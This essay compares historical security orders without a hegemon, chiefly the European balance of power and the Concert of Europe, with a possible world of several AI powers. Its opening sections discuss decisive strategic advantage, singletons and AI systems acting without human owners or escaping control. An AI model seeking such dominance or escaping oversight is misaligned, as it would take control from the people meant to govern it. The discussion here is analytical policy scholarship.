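# Security orders without a hegemon and what they imply for a world of many AI powers

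## What it means for security to rest on many powers

A security order is the set of arrangements, formal or informal, that keep states from conquering and fighting one another. Some orders depend on a hegemon, a single power strong enough to set and enforce the rules for all the others, as Rome did around the Mediterranean. Others have depended on several great powers, states so strong that the rest must take them into account in any general settlement. Europe's great powers checked one another through a shifting balance of power in the eighteenth century and consulted in the Concert of Europe after Napoleon's defeat. The United States and the Soviet Union later deterred each other with the threat of nuclear retaliation. These orders worked for a time without a hegemon, but each also broke down or came close to it.

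People who study artificial intelligence are interested in this history because several actors may control advanced AI at the same time. If none of them can defeat the rest, they will have to coexist, much as the great powers did. Whether they could do so safely depends on why the earlier orders lasted.

Theorists use the word anarchy for the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements between them. It does not mean disorder. Canada and the United States share a peaceful border, even though no higher authority could make either keep its word to the other.

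States have sought security without a hegemon in several ways. Balancing means arming or allying against a state that threatens to dominate, as Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria did against Napoleon in 1813. In a concert, the great powers consult and restrain one another by agreed practice. In 1830, for example, five of them sent envoys to London to decide together on the future of Belgium, which had just revolted against Dutch rule. Deterrence relies on fear of retaliation. Soviet and American leaders could each expect a nuclear strike on the other's cities to bring one down on their own.

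The security dilemma is that steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe. It arises because weapons acquired for safety look much the same as weapons for conquest. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares a state with a householder, who can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. A state rarely has such a harmless option. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy able to do that could also raid another country's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies, whatever the British intended.

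Jervis borrowed a parable from Rousseau to show how much damage fear can do even among states that all want peace. If a group of hunters all stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, that hunter gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter would most like all of them to hunt the stag. The second choice is to chase a rabbit while the others stay, the third is for everyone to chase rabbits, and the last is to stay while someone else leaves. A peaceful state has the same ranking, with disarming in place of hunting the stag and arming in place of chasing a rabbit. It would most like everyone to disarm, but it dreads being the only one to do so.

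In a 1903 memorandum, the British officer W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia could also build one. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. Nicholson favoured building. Jervis, who quotes the memorandum, points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

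### Three things called stability

Writers often call an order stable without defining the term. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) defines stability as a combination of three conditions: no single nation becomes dominant, most members survive, and large-scale war does not occur. It is safer to consider these conditions separately, because an order can meet one at the expense of another.

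No single power dominated Europe in the eighteenth century, but its great powers fought each other repeatedly, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided all of Poland among themselves. According to the Saass22 Wiki's summary of Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977), a standard text on order among states, the chief function of a balance of power is to preserve the system of states rather than peace, and preserving the balance can require war. Peace can also exist without a balance of power, since a hegemon may suppress war among all the states it dominates.

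An optimist who expects many AI powers to be stable may mean that nobody will rule the world or that nobody will start a catastrophic war. The first claim is weaker, and evidence for it is not evidence for the second. Europe's states could survive repeated wars against a would-be hegemon when armies fought with muskets, but a nuclear war fought to preserve a balance of power could destroy the states that balance was meant to protect.

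### Many AI powers or one

In a distributed AI world, several independent actors hold advanced AI and none can impose its will on the rest. States are the obvious actors. Firms might also count, although a firm normally answers to the law of some government, so the anarchy is between governments rather than between a firm and its own government. A stranger possibility is AI systems that act without direction from a human owner.

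Counting the powers could be hard. Katja Grace (2014) observed in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of reading-group notes, that the copies of one AI program might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still not be a single power, because different parties could own the copies and use them for different goals.

The alternative is that one actor gets far ahead of the rest. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In practice, the actor must be able to overcome all its rivals together, not just the strongest of them, so the lead it needs depends on how strong those rivals are at the time. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that world domination may also require much more power than destruction does.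 The ability to ruin the world with nuclear weapons does not give a state the ability to rule it. An actor that used its lead to take permanent control would become what Bostrom called a singleton, a single global decision-maker strong enough to solve all major coordination problems.

Bostrom argues that the likelihood of such a lead depends on how fast AI capability grows. Leading technical projects in the past have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If an AI project's capability grows explosively once it passes some point, a rival that is only slightly behind may still be far weaker at the critical moment. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's notes, doubted that a project would gain such a lead. He argued that new technologies usually spread, because an inventor gains more by selling or leasing them than by hoarding them, and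 that a small group with better tools still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

A reader objected that conquest does not require half the world's output, only enough of the right kind to beat the armies. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. These figures depend heavily on the starting budget (a team with a hundred times the money would need a hundredth of the gain), so the argument should not rely much on them. The two positions were closer than they look, because Christiano agreed that very fast change, especially if it surprised most of the world, could produce a decisive advantage, but saw no persuasive reason to expect it.

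Some people would welcome a world in which no AI power pulls far ahead of the rest. If a single AI, or the few people who control it, will settle the future, their first serious mistake may be impossible to correct. Among many powers, others can contain a failure and learn from it, and weaker powers can combine against a leader that none of them could face alone. Retaliation might also keep the peace. Seth Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that credible threats to answer attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects this and many similar proposals.

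Others have reason to find the prospect alarming. Each additional holder of advanced AI may misuse it or lose control of it, and where attack is easy, one reckless actor can be enough to cause serious harm. Competition may also weaken the careful powers, since one that puts effort into safety or human welfare can lose ground to one that puts everything into growth. This could happen even if every AI system started out with good aims. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022) that combines a security dilemma with features of a patent race. In the model, closely matched competitors were particularly dangerous, and investment in safety could even raise the risk because it encouraged developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

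A single dominant power could end such a race, at least by Bostrom's definition of a singleton, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should trust it with everything else. The preference for many powers is much easier to defend if they would keep the peace, and people look to history for evidence of whether they would.

### Reasoning from precedent

Writers advising on AI most often draw on nuclear history. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched journals, preprints and policy reports and selected 43 works that draw explicitly on the nuclear experience to advise on AI. Some concern the first years of a transformative technology, when scientists could see the bomb coming and tried to control it. Others deal with strategy between rivals, international institutions, or safety rules inside one country. The practice is widespread, but the count can't show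 whether it is a good one, because Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, which leaves out writers who briefly considered the comparison and dropped it.

The reasoning goes wrong most visibly when someone borrows an institution because two technologies look alike. Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses and could do enormous harm, so people propose an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But private companies do most AI development, and governments have had no common shock like Hiroshima to make them agree about the danger. The agency's inspectors also track physical material, while AI is largely software. Several scholars in Hatz's review therefore treat advanced chips as the nearest equivalent to uranium. The match is only partial, because chips emit no detectable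 radiation and nothing in the nuclear world quite corresponds to releasing a trained model that others can then run. Most of these scholars also agree that the phrase "arms race" is a poor fit for a technology with uses across the whole economy.

Hatz still defends the analogy, for reasons that do not require the two cases to be closely alike. Strategists can borrow the nuclear age's vocabulary for deterrence and arms control. They can also draw warnings from it, such as the fate of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which Soviet leaders rejected as an attempt to cement American dominance. And they can cite it as a precedent to make a bold proposal more credible. All this seems right, but it does not support a forecast. Predicting that rival AI powers will keep the peace because rival nuclear powers did means generalizing from one example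 and assuming that the two cases are alike in whatever respect kept the peace.

We can test a historical analogy by finding what made the old order hold and checking whether that cause is present in the new case. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) do this for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability would mean for AI.

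Deutsch and Singer thought several great powers were less prone to war than two, partly because governments have limited attention. Among *N* powers there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers form one pair and five form ten. A government that divides its attention equally gives each rival 1/(*N* − 1) of it, which is all of it with one rival and a quarter with four. If a state must give an opponent some minimum share of its attention before it can move towards armed conflict, adding powers makes such conflicts rarer.

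Deutsch and Singer argued in 1964 that having many powers favors peace because governments have limited attention to give each rival. Even if that was true of governments then, a government with capable AI might be able to watch four rivals as closely as its predecessors watched one. The number of powers would be the same, but the reason for peace would be gone. Deutsch and Singer also didn't think that having many powers guaranteed permanent safety. In their model, even systems of many powers destroy themselves in the long run, though a world of two tight blocs is markedly less stable.

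### Five questions for any order

Jervis begins his explanation of why states are not always at war by pointing out that they are hard to destroy. A state that can survive a surprise attack, or a rival's cheating on a treaty, can wait and see, while one that cannot has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Americans debating the hydrogen bomb disagreed about which kind of state theirs was. Opponents of a crash programme believed the country had enough of a safety margin to live with a Soviet lead, while supporters believed such a lead would make catastrophe nearly certain.

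The answers to five questions largely determine how much margin the members of an order have and what they are tempted to do with it.

1. Could an attacker expect to win? Where defence is easier than attack, even a frightened state can sit tight. Where attack is easier, a peaceful one may feel that it has to strike. Leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, so a mistaken expectation can do as much harm as a correct one.

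2. Could a victim still hit back? A state may have no means of stopping an attack and yet be able to make it ruinous for the attacker. Nuclear deterrence relied on this much more than on defence.

3. Could rivals see each other's strength? Governments cannot balance against a threat they have not noticed, and they have little reason to honour a limit on weapons if they cannot check that the other side does.

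4. Did power shift slowly enough for others to respond? Alliances and armaments take time. A state that expects to be weaker later has a motive for preventive attack, which means attacking now for that reason, and promises may not remove the motive. Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind themselves, let alone their successors, to the policy they hold today. Theorists call this a commitment problem.

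5. Were the strongest members content with the settlement? The stag hunters at least all wanted the stag. A great power that would rather overturn the order than live in it will treat the others' restraint as an opening. The question concerns only the strongest, and a good answer to it may be no comfort to anyone else: Russia, Prussia and Austria could all be satisfied with a map that had no Poland on it.

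## The European balance of power, 1713 to 1815

When Charles II of Spain died childless in 1700, he left his throne to a grandson of Louis XIV of France. The inheritance included Milan, southern Italy, the southern Netherlands and an enormous American empire. Britain, Austria and the Dutch Republic went to war to keep the French royal family from gaining so much, and they backed an Austrian archduke as a rival king of Spain. In 1711 the archduke inherited Austria when his elder brother died. An allied victory would now unite Austria with Spain, which British ministers thought little better than uniting France with Spain. They were already talking to France in secret, and they kept seeking peace and left Austria to fight on without them.

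Under the treaties of Utrecht (1713) and Rastatt (1714), the French prince Philip V kept Spain and its colonies but gave up his claim to the French throne. Austria took Milan, Naples and the southern Netherlands, and Britain took Gibraltar and Minorca. In their treaty, Britain and Spain said they meant to secure peace "by an equal balance of power" (quoted in EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history). Europeans had earlier pictured the balance as two opposing weights. Once Austria, France, Britain, Prussia and Russia all counted as great powers, statesmen had to think about combinations of alliances instead.

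### Alliances, money and land

Alliances changed often. Within four years of Utrecht, Britain had allied with France, its recent enemy, against Spain. In the 1740s it supported Austria against France and Prussia. In 1756 it allied with Prussia, and Austria joined France, which Austria's rulers had fought on and off for more than two centuries. Britain usually wanted a partner that would keep the strongest continental power busy on land, and cared less about which country that was.

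Britain often paid others to fight because it had a large navy, a small army and better credit than its rivals. From 1758 it gave Prussia £670,000 a year to help it stay in the war against France, Austria and Russia.

Great powers also used land to keep their relative strength steady. If one gained a province, the others asked for something of similar value, a practice diplomats called compensation. These gains usually came at the expense of a weaker state.

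*Europe's Classical Balance of Power* (1955), by the historian Edward Gulick, reconstructs how the statesmen of the period understood their own actions. They put the independence of states ahead of peace, much as Hedley Bull later described. They also had a reason to be moderate in victory, because a defeated great power might be a useful ally ten years later.

In *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), the Scottish philosopher David Hume thought the principle was common sense and that the wiser ancients had followed it. He admired Hiero, king of Syracuse, who was allied with Rome but sent help to its rival Carthage. Hiero reasoned that if Carthage fell, nobody would be left to restrain the Romans.

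Hume was much less happy with how his own country applied the idea. He thought Britain could have made peace in 1692 on the terms it accepted in 1697, and in 1743 on the terms it accepted in 1748. He blamed more than half of Britain's wars with France, and all of its public debt, more on British vehemence than on its neighbours' ambition. Britain's allies had also learned to treat its strength as their own, so they refused reasonable terms and kept fighting at British expense. Hume's example was Maria Theresa of Austria. British enthusiasm had encouraged her to reject an agreement with Prussia that he believed would have restored peace.

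The American historian Paul Schroeder argued in *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994) that the balance of power, as eighteenth-century governments practised it, was itself a cause of war. Under the rule of compensation, any state's gain gave every other state a claim to gains of its own, so a local quarrel could easily become a general one. In 1740 Frederick II of Prussia seized the rich Austrian province of Silesia. France and Bavaria joined in to get their own shares of Maria Theresa's inheritance, and Austria spent much of the next 23 years trying to get Silesia back. By 1757 Austria's allies were planning to reduce Prussia to a minor state, also in the name of restoring a balance.

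Governments had no agreed way to measure power, so a minister who wanted a province could always describe the acquisition as a correction to the balance. In *A Genealogy of the Balance of Power*, Morten Skumsrud Andersen (2016) traced how politicians and diplomats used the phrase in disputes from the mid-seventeenth century onwards. Andersen concluded that shifts in the "balance" depended more on how people used the concept than on any assessment of territory or strength.

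I find Schroeder persuasive on how wars spread, but less so on why there were so many, because ambitious rulers wanted land before anyone spoke of an equal balance. His best evidence is the contrast with the calmer decades after the Vienna settlement of 1815, but exhaustion after a generation of war may explain part of that calm.

### When a state is safe

*A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986), by Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook, models when shifting alliances protect a state. In the model, states share a fixed amount of power, and any coalition with more than half of it can defeat the states outside it and divide up what they own. Each state wants more power but puts survival first. A state is "essential" if it could turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one by joining.

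If three states have 120, 100 and 80 units of power, a coalition needs more than 150 of the total 300 to win. No state can win alone, but any two can win together, since even the weakest pair has 180, so every state is essential.

This does not stop the two strongest states from planning to divide up the third. But the weakest can protect itself by giving the strongest 30 units, more than a third of its own power. The shares become 150, 100 and 50. The leader has gained without fighting and now holds exactly half the total, and with any more it could conquer both of the others. The middle state therefore can't safely join an attack on the weakest, because if the leader took even one unit of the spoils, it could conquer the middle state next. The two weaker states have to stand together, and the leader cannot beat them, so the weakest keeps its independence.

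Now suppose four states have 110, 90, 80 and 20 units. Any two of the larger three can win without the smallest, and the smallest plus one other has at most 130 and loses, so no winning coalition needs the smallest state. It can't protect itself by giving its resources to the leader either, because all 20 units would bring the leader only to 130, which is less than half the total. The other three can divide those 20 units among themselves without any of them reaching half.

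A small state is not always in this position. If the shares were 140, 80, 60 and 20, the smallest state could give the leader a majority, or join the other two to block the leader with a combined 160. It still has only 20 units, but every other state now has a reason to want it to survive. If one state held 160, no other state would be essential, whatever its size.

The model leaves out distance, law and the difficulty of knowing how strong each state is. It also shows which states the others could safely destroy, but not that they will. Denmark and Portugal survived the eighteenth century, though the great powers could have formed winning coalitions without either.

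Poland, one of the largest countries in Europe, did not survive. A single member of its parliament could block legislation and break up the session, and its neighbours worked to preserve that rule. Its army was tiny for a country of its size. In 1772 Austria feared that Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire would bring Russian power to the Danube. Frederick of Prussia promoted a settlement in which Russia would restrain its demands on the Ottomans and take Polish land instead, while Austria and Prussia took shares of their own. The three powers avoided a possible war, and Poland lost nearly a third of its territory and about a third of its people.

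The Poles tried to become stronger. Their parliament voted in 1788 for an army of 100,000 and abolished the single-member veto in 1791. Prussia expected a war with Austria and signed an alliance with Poland in 1790, but it then settled its quarrel with Austria and needed the Poles much less. When Russia invaded in 1792 to undo the reforms, Prussia refused to help Poland, and the next year it joined Russia in a second partition. Russia, Prussia and Austria took the rest of the country in 1795, after a Polish uprising.

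This fits the model well, but timing also mattered, and the model's arithmetic omits it. A reformed Poland with an effective army might have become a state that another power needed, so its neighbours had good reason to act before that happened.

### Europe and everywhere else

No ruler conquered all of Europe in these centuries, and one possible explanation is balancing, in which great powers ally against the strongest among them. Jack Levy and William Thompson tested part of this explanation by studying when such alliances formed between 1495 and 1999. *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe* (2005) reports a strong tendency to balance only when the strongest power held about a third or more of the system's military capabilities. When it held less, other powers often had more pressing enemies.

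*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) compared alliances in Europe with alliances in the global maritime system over five centuries. Coalitions often formed against the leading power in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. The more naval power one state had, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it, and states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers mostly want access to markets, while a dominant land power may want its neighbours' territory. That helps to explain why Britain could be the richest and strongest state at sea and still find so many partners against France.

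Counting alliances is a limited test of the balance of power. Governments sign them for many reasons, including a share of the spoils, and a coalition may form against a would-be hegemon without being the reason that state failed.

A second group of scholars thought Europe was the wrong place to test balance of power theory, because theorists had derived it from European history. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) presents eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years, and its companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), sets out their design. The cases include the Assyrian Empire and its neighbours from 900 BCE, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia up to 1900. For each, the contributors asked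 whether one state came to dominate and whether others had tried to prevent it by allying, arming or copying the leader's methods. An alliance counted as balancing only if it was aimed at a potential hegemon, not just a local rival.

Hegemony repeatedly emerged. States sometimes balanced, but often too late, too weakly or against the wrong opponent. Hume had noticed the same failure among Rome's neighbours, who let Rome subdue them one after another and in several cases helped it.

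The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. Wohlforth and colleagues reject the idea that *all* systems of states tend towards balance, but Levy and Thompson apply the theory only to Europe and "perhaps to some other autonomous continental systems". The disagreement is about whether it extends to those other systems. Ancient China was a continental system with many warring states, and Hui (2005) found that similar processes there and in early modern Europe led to opposite outcomes. In China, the state of Qin finished conquering all its rivals in 221 BCE.

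Definitions also account for some of the difference. Kaufman and colleagues classify a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it, even when strong neighbours such as Rome's rival Parthia remain outside its control. There would be fewer hegemonies under a definition that required control of the whole system.

Geography may explain why Europe came out differently. A conqueror in the middle of the continent faced Britain across the Channel and Russia across a vast plain, and nobody had the means to subdue both. Kaufman and colleagues describe a similar, older argument by the German historian Ludwig Dehio that new powers entering from the edges repeatedly rescued the European balance. But a power from the edge can also conquer the others, as Qin did from the western edge of the Chinese world and Rome did from outside the Greek one. Britain was a safer rescuer because its small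 army had little prospect of conquering the continent.

Kaufman and colleagues also found no consistent effect from mountains and seas. Mountains may have kept the Greeks apart, but they did not stop the Medes from uniting Iran, and the Romans used the Mediterranean as a transport route. How well a conqueror could govern and tax new territory also mattered a great deal. An empire that draws soldiers and money from each conquest becomes harder to stop with every victory, regardless of geography.

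Daniel Nexon, a political scientist who reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory, sensibly concluded in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) that the evidence contradicts the strong versions of the theory. A weaker version can still be defended if it separates the pressures that lead states to balance from the prediction that a balance will result.

### Twenty years to stop France

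Revolutionary and Napoleonic France came closer than any other state of the period to overturning the European balance of power. The other great powers fought it in a series of coalitions, but none included all of them until 1813.

| Coalition | Great powers fighting France | Great powers not fighting France | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia, Britain | Russia | Prussia made peace in 1795, Austria in 1797 |
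| Second, 1798–1802 | Britain, Austria, Russia | Prussia | Russia withdrew, Austria made peace in 1801, Britain in 1802 |
| Third, 1805 | Britain, Austria, Russia | Prussia | Austria made peace after defeat at Austerlitz |
| Fourth, 1806–07 | Britain, Prussia, Russia | Austria | Prussia and Russia made peace at Tilsit |
| Fifth, 1809 | Britain, Austria | Prussia, Russia | Austria made peace after defeat at Wagram |
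| Sixth, 1813–14 | Britain, Austria, Prussia, Russia | None | Napoleon abdicated |

Part of the trouble was free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to provide it. Suppose that stopping France would take 10 units of effort and would be worth 6 to each of three powers. Together they would gain 18, so the effort is worth making. But none of them would make it alone, and each would prefer the other two to do the work. Distance increases the temptation, because a state far from the danger can hope that those nearby will have to fight anyway.

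In 1794 Britain and the Dutch Republic agreed to pay for some 62,000 Prussian soldiers to fight the French. Prussia did little with them and gave much of its attention to helping put down the uprising in Poland. Britain stopped paying, and the following April Prussia made a separate peace with France. The partition of Poland had kept the eastern powers on tolerable terms with each other, but it also distracted two of them from France, which was a much greater danger.

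Compensation had helped rivals keep pace with each other, but France used it to exploit these divisions by buying off its rivals one at a time. In 1797 it gave Austria most of the territory of the Venetian republic in return for peace and the southern Netherlands. In 1805 Napoleon offered Prussia the German state of Hanover, which belonged to the British king. After the Treaty of Tilsit in 1807, Russia was free to take Finland from Sweden.

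The other powers also had trouble recognizing the threat. Kaufman and colleagues point out that when several states have ambitions, it may be unclear which is the real threat, and a move against one can help another. In the 1790s Austria and Prussia distrusted each other at least as much as they feared the French republic. Many people expected the Revolution to weaken France.

The Revolution strengthened France militarily because it brought a new way of raising armies. Eighteenth-century rulers relied heavily on long-serving professionals, who were expensive to train and slow to replace. In August 1793 the French government declared the whole population liable to serve the war effort and called up unmarried men aged 18 to 25. By the following year it had roughly 750,000 soldiers. France could now lose men at a rate that would have ruined an older kind of army, so its generals could seek large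 battles that their predecessors had good reason to avoid.

Rivals can in principle restore a balance by copying what made the leader strong. But Kaufman and colleagues observe that reforms that strengthen a state usually take something away from powerful people inside it, who then resist. A king who wanted an army like France's had to arm his subjects and give them a reason to fight. Prussia began serious reform only after Napoleon destroyed its army in 1806 and it lost about half its territory in the peace of 1807. It had a large citizen militia in the field by 1813, twenty years after the French call-up.

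By then Napoleon had come close to ruling the continent. EHNE describes Prussia and Austria in these years as vassal states, and both supplied troops when he invaded Russia in 1812. Schroeder took this record as evidence that states under severe threat often hide, bargain or join the stronger side instead of balancing against it. In his view, the powers eventually united because Napoleon would not accept any settlement they could tolerate.

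The events of 1813 support him on this point. Napoleon had lost most of an army of around half a million in Russia, yet Austria still hesitated to fight and first offered to mediate, on terms that would have left France far larger than it had been before the Revolution. Napoleon refused, and Austria joined Russia, Prussia and Britain in August. A more moderate conqueror might have kept much of what he had won.

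The allies had also learned to guard against free-riding. At Chaumont in March 1814, the four powers each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make a separate peace. Britain also promised £5 million for the year, divided equally among the other three. Each government now knew what the others had promised and could see if they failed to deliver it.

### What survived

The order was better at preventing lasting domination than at providing the other two things people mean by stability. Napoleon dominated the continent for only a few years. A coalition ended his supremacy, but it took a disastrous French campaign and much French stubbornness to bring that coalition together.

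The five great powers also survived, though Prussia only narrowly. Among the smaller members, Poland and Venice disappeared, and in 1803 a reorganisation of Germany under French pressure abolished more than a hundred small states and free cities. If the balance of power protected the independence of states, it did so mainly for the strong ones.

The balance of power did not keep the peace. From 1733 to 1815, the great powers never went more than about fifteen years without some of them fighting each other. Levy (2014) found in *War in the Modern Great Power System* that over five centuries such wars became less frequent but more serious in every respect except duration. According to EHNE, by 1815 the great powers still reserved the right to fight for their own interests, but all wanted to avoid another general war, which none could be certain of surviving intact.

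## The Concert of Europe, 1815 to 1856

For almost forty years after Napoleon's final defeat, no European great power went to war with another. Britain, Russia, Austria, Prussia and defeated France agreed on a new map of Europe at the Congress of Vienna in 1814 and 1815, and then regularly consulted one another before changing it. This arrangement became known as the Concert of Europe. By most accounts, it ended with the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856.

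The Concert's peace was mainly a peace among the great powers. *Territory and Commitment* (Slantchev 2005) cites a count of 34 European wars between 1715 and 1814, with great powers fighting each other 20 times. In the Concert era there were 13 wars, and only the Crimean War set great powers against each other. If the era ended in 1856, wars were about as frequent as before, at roughly one every three years.

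### The bargain at Vienna

The victors quarrelled badly over the spoils. Tsar Alexander I of Russia wanted most of Poland, which his army already occupied, and Prussia wanted all of Saxony. According to the French minister Talleyrand, Alexander said of his troops in Poland, "Let them drive me out if they can!" In January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty to stop Prussia from taking Saxony, and for a few days the recent allies seemed close to war. Alexander got most of what he wanted in Poland and then stopped backing Prussia, which had to settle for part of Saxony and a large territory on the Rhine.

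Prussia's control of the Rhineland put its army on the route of any French advance into Germany. To the north, the powers joined Belgium to Holland in an enlarged Kingdom of the Netherlands. To the south, they strengthened Sardinia and gave Austria Lombardy and Venetia. Before the wars there had been more than 350 German states. The powers kept fewer than 40 and joined them in a loose confederation, which was hard to invade and too divided to attack anyone. Britain wanted no land on the continent and kept its naval rights and most colonial questions off the agenda.

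The victors treated France leniently, even after Napoleon's return and his defeat at Waterloo. It kept roughly its borders of 1790, though it had to pay 700 million francs and support an army of occupation. The Duke of Wellington had argued that a harsher peace would last only until France saw a chance to recover its losses. In 1818, at a congress in Aix-la-Chapelle, the victors agreed to withdraw their troops early and admitted France to their meetings, but they also quietly renewed their alliance against it.

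### How the powers consulted

In November 1815 the four victors promised to meet periodically to discuss their common interests. Some meetings were congresses, which monarchs or foreign ministers attended, but after 1822 nearly all were conferences of ambassadors. *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) lists 26 meetings up to 1913, 15 of them by 1856. Lascurettes thinks the most important rule was that no power should change Europe's borders without consulting the others.

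The Concert had no permanent staff and hardly any written procedure. It also had no veto (Müller 2019, *The Concert of Europe*), so a power that disliked a decision could stand aside while the others went ahead. When the powers intervened together, they usually promised in writing not to seek territory or special influence. Such promises were easy to make, but if a power broke one, the others could cite it in their complaints.

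The purpose of alliances changed too. Eighteenth-century governments had mostly allied against an enemy. After 1815, governments often allied with a state to control it, a practice some statesmen called "grouping". McMillan (2007), in *The Conduct of Conduct*, describes several methods. A government might join an ally's military expedition to limit what the ally did, or insist that the ally act on behalf of all five powers and on terms they had set. McMillan adds that these methods often failed. George Canning, British foreign secretary from 1822, had little patience with the powers' meetings, which he called "useless if we are in agreement, dangerous if we are not".

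### Rival explanations

Slantchev argues that the Vienna settlement was self-enforcing, meaning that the powers upheld it out of self-interest, without a higher authority forcing them to. The strongest powers, Britain and Russia, had obtained what they most wanted. France and Prussia had not, but under the settlement's borders neither could make a large gain without hurting other states strong enough to resist.

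This partly solves the free-riding problem that had weakened the coalitions against Napoleon. In the earlier example, where an effort of 10 was worth 6 to each of three powers, none would act alone. If the borders concentrate the danger on one power, so that success is worth 12 to it and 3 to each of the others, the total is still 18, but that power now has reason to act alone. British diplomats described enforcement in much this way in 1818, writing that the treaties obliged nobody to defend the settlement and left it to the injured states to defend their own rights.

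Paul Schroeder thought that statesmen's aims had changed because two decades of war had taught governments that the old competition would ruin them. His article *Did the Vienna Settlement Rest on a Balance of Power?* (2004, first published in 1992) attributes the peace to shared rules, respect for law and a balance of rights and duties. Slantchev objects that Schroeder infers the new aims from the peaceful behaviour they are supposed to explain, and never shows why so many governments acquired them at once.

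A third account assumes a less complete change in attitudes. Jervis, in *From Balance to Concert* (1985), argues that concerts form only after a great war against a would-be hegemon. The war leaves the winners with ties to one another, a common fear of the loser and a horror of fighting again. They therefore restrain themselves deliberately, expecting the others to do the same.

Jervis explains this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does best by cheating while the other cooperates, but both do badly if both cheat. Suppose two governments each gain 3 a year while they cooperate and 1 a year while they compete, and a government that cheats a trusting partner gets 5 that year. If cheating ends cooperation for good, the cheat gains an extra 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. If the danger of another great war lowers the result of competing to −5 a year,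 and opposition from the other allies cuts the cheat's reward to 4, the cheat gains only an extra 1 in the first year and loses 8 in every later year.

Jervis counts only three concerts in modern history, and the two that followed the world wars lasted about a year each. After 1945 the victors divided Germany, which removed the common danger that might have held them together.

Exhaustion and fear of revolution are part of Jervis's account, but some writers give them more weight. Müller traces the Concert to war weariness. Slantchev replies that other terrible wars, such as the Seven Years' War, produced no comparable restraint. Fear of revolution is more specific to the period. Rulers believed that war and revolution caused each other, and they largely stopped encouraging revolts in rival states.

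The last explanation is the least helpful to anyone looking for an order without a hegemon. In 1816 Russia had about 800,000 soldiers. Britain had 255,000, Austria 220,000, France 132,000 and Prussia 130,000, so on paper the Russian army was larger than the other four combined. Britain dominated the seas. Schroeder thought nothing could have stopped these two from imposing their will on Europe whenever they agreed. If their dominance was the source of order, the Concert was closer to a partnership of two hegemons than to a society of five equals. Slantchev accepts that the two were dominant but thinks their rivalry over the Ottoman Empire made joint rule unlikely. Gruner's *Was There a Reformed Balance of Power System* defends a more conventional balance-of-power reading.

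### Naples, 1820 to 1821

In July 1820 rebels forced the king of Naples to accept a constitution. Austria had the most to fear, because it ruled northern Italy and relied on friendly monarchs in the rest of the peninsula. Its foreign minister, Metternich, wanted to send an army. Alexander and the French government hoped to leave Naples with a constitution of some kind. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, was content for Austria to act in Italy but rejected any general right to suppress revolutions.

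Austria, Russia and Prussia claimed such a right at a congress in Troppau that autumn. Castlereagh answered that only the danger in a particular case could justify intervention, and only as an exception. After another congress at Laibach, Austria invaded and restored the king's full powers. A council of allied ministers went with him to supervise the new government. Austrian troops stayed until 1827, although Slantchev describes Austria as withdrawing once it had restored order. Austria annexed nothing.

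Slantchev's theory predicts that the other powers would let Austria invade Naples, since the invasion left borders unchanged and took place in a region they already accepted as Austria's sphere. Fear of revolution would also have led them to allow it, and helps to explain why Britain, which had least to fear, did not take part. Schroeder and Jervis would expect Austria to seek approval first, and it spent months doing so. Anglo-Russian predominance explains less, because Britain stayed out and Alexander came to share Metternich's view. The case is a weak test of restraint, because Austria did not want Neapolitan land and no other great power was prepared to fight for the constitution.

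### Greece, 1821 to 1830

When the Greeks rebelled against the Ottoman Empire in 1821, Tsar Alexander was tempted to intervene. He had a huge army, a weak neighbour and a popular cause, since Russians and Greeks shared the Orthodox faith. Castlereagh feared that the Ottoman Empire would be partitioned as Poland had been. Yet Britain threatened only to stay neutral, and Austria only to withhold its moral support. Alexander sent the sultan an ultimatum but didn't go to war.

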